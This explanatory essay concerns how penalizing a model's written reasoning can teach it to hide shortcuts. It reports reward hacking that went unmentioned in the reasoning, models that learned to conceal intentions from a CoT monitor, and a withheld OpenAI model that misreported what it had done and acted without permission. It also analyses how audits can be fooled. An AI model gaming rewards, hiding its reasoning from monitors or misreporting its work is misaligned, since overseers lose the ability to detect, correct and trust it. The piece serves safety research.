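Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

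During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks, so they do not show how often the model cheated. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that number then rose by 26%, as did the signs of shortcuts in its solutions.

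| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by 10%. Hacking-related terms fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

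A change of this size can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose the audit counts only the shortcuts that a model mentions, and allows them in at most 5% of tasks. A model that takes shortcuts in 6% of tasks and mentions 88.8% of them has a measured rate of 5.3%, so it fails. After training like Google's, the model takes shortcuts in 7.6% of tasks, but its measured rate is 4.8%, so it passes.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The rise in shortcuts may have a different cause, since ordinary training also rewards any shortcut that raises the score. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

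### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

A simple example, which is not from Google's report, helps explain the result. Suppose a model earns 5 extra points of reward by using a shortcut. It loses 1 point if it leaves the shortcut out of its written reasoning, perhaps because writing out a plan makes the plan easier to carry out. Training subtracts a penalty whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

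With a penalty of 2, the model loses 2 if it keeps mentioning the shortcut, 5 if it gives the shortcut up and 1 if it uses the shortcut but leaves it out of its reasoning. It therefore loses least by keeping the shortcut and not mentioning it. Raising the penalty to 20 increases the loss from mentioning the shortcut to 20, but the other two losses are still 5 and 1. The tenfold increase therefore has no effect on the model's behaviour, much as a stricter laboratory limit would have had no effect on Volkswagen's software.

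The result changes if leaving out the shortcut is harder than giving it up:

| Penalty | Cheapest response if silence costs 1 | Cheapest response if silence costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | take the shortcut and mention it | take the shortcut and mention it |
| 2 | take the shortcut silently | take the shortcut and mention it |
| 20 | take the shortcut silently | give up the shortcut |

A larger penalty therefore helps only if the model can avoid it more easily by working honestly than by hiding its shortcuts. If mentions of shortcuts disappear, a developer cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether the model has stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them.

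Real training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, without comparing the drawbacks of each response in advance, and those drawbacks vary from task to task. This simple model switches completely from one response to another, whereas Google's model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

It may be getting easier for models to keep shortcuts out of their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The ability to control what the written reasoning contains can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written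 by other models. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Developers may also not know how easily a model can control its written reasoning when they release it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

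Measuring these pressures would be better than inferring them after training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. In a case like Google's, a developer would want to know how strongly training favours silent shortcuts over honest solutions.

### Penalizing outcomes that can be checked

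One remedy is to ignore the reasoning during training and penalize shortcuts in the finished work, so that leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning doesn't change the penalty. If the work is a program, for example, trainers could look for shortcuts by running it on new cases.

The size of the penalty matters again because it has to make up for the shortcuts that the check misses. If the check catches a shortcut with probability q, the average penalty for taking one is q times the full penalty P. Giving up the 5 extra points is better when qP is more than 5, so P must be more than 5 if the check catches every shortcut and more than 25 if it catches a fifth of them.

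Checks also make false accusations. If a check wrongly flags honest work with probability f, the condition becomes

P > 5 / (q − f)

Honest work then loses an average of fP. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Share of shortcuts caught | Penalty needed | Average loss for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 27.8 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 2% or less | no penalty works | – |

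A weak check therefore needs a larger penalty, and that penalty falls more heavily on honest work, which may discourage unusual but legitimate solutions. Developers can reduce both problems by improving the check, but that may require expert reviewers or many more test cases. Some tasks, such as writing a strategy report, may have no reliable check.

A model can also learn to exploit a check on outcomes. If some kinds of shortcut are easier to catch than others, the penalty will push the model towards the kinds that the check misses, and the share caught will fall as training continues. A developer who set the penalty using the share caught before training could therefore make it too small. Raising the penalty would help only while the check still caught some of the remaining shortcuts more often than it flagged honest work.

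### Keeping the reasoning out of training

A second remedy is to reserve some signals for the audit. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz states the rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the techniques they use to find out whether it is misbehaving. Training on those techniques teaches the model to defeat them, and the developer can no longer see problems when it matters most.

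The rule means giving up a very good training signal. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, one language model read the reasoning of another, such as o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it checked, since GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini.

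When the researchers added such a monitor to the training reward and optimized only lightly, the models became more capable and better aligned. With enough optimization pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning, as Mowshowitz explains in discussing the paper.

As with overoptimization of a reward model, a developer could try to get the early benefit and stop before the decline. But it is hard to know when to stop, because a model's reasoning can look equally clean whether it has stopped using shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them. To find the turning point, the developer needs another way to detect shortcuts. A second monitor may not provide one if it shares the first one's errors, as reward models in an ensemble often do.

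The example with the 5-point shortcut shows roughly what the developer gives up. At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts. If a monitor caught all of those, had a false-alarm rate of 2% and didn't affect what the model wrote, a penalty of about 5.8 would be enough, and honest work would lose 0.12 on average. A check on outcomes that catches only 20% of shortcuts needs a penalty of 27.8 and takes an average of 0.56 from honest work, nearly five times as much. The smaller penalty is enough only if the model keeps mentioning its shortcuts while training penalizes it for doing so.

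Keeping a signal out of training also takes constant care. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research lists several accidents at Anthropic. The most recent exposed about 8% of the model Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end.

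Whether an exposure of 8% matters depends partly on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, suppose 8% of the reasoning is exposed to training and every mention in that part is penalized. With a penalty of 2, the model loses 0.16 on average by mentioning its shortcuts and 1 by staying silent, so it has no incentive to stop mentioning them. With a penalty of 20, it loses 1.6 on average by mentioning them, so it loses less by staying silent. Choosing the larger penalty for safety would therefore make a harmless leak harmful.

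Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority. It praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the training reward, and says those models seem quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. Developers who rely on readable reasoning as evidence need to check their training code for leaks of reasoning into the reward as carefully as they check the model.

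Even without leaks, fixing a problem that the audit found passes some information from the audit into training, as does retesting a Seldonian model on the same data. A developer who trains four versions of a model and discards the one with the most suspicious reasoning selects against such reasoning once, while a penalty in the reward does so throughout training. An occasional decision like this does much less damage than the penalty, but the damage adds up over many rounds.

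### A failed audit at OpenAI

An audit is useful only if the developer will act on a failure, which can be expensive. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex within days or weeks.

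In a Wall Street Journal interview, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

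OpenAI dropped a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Airbus, by contrast, was able to strengthen the A380's wing and keep the design.

A simple penalty could make the first of these faults worse. If training penalized a model each time it admitted to exceeding its instructions, the model could either stay within them or admit less. Comparing its account with a log of its actions would avoid this, because the penalty could then apply to the action whether or not the model reported it.

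OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for shortcuts that earn a high score without completing the task as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, taking them in 0.8% of trials, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

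Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. A large safety margin could have that effect, but this is one reviewer's impression and doesn't identify a cause.

The low rate of shortcuts is consistent with OpenAI's stated plan to improve the safety of future models. However, neither the plan nor the test results show how OpenAI prepared GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether the tests that the model's predecessor failed influenced its training.
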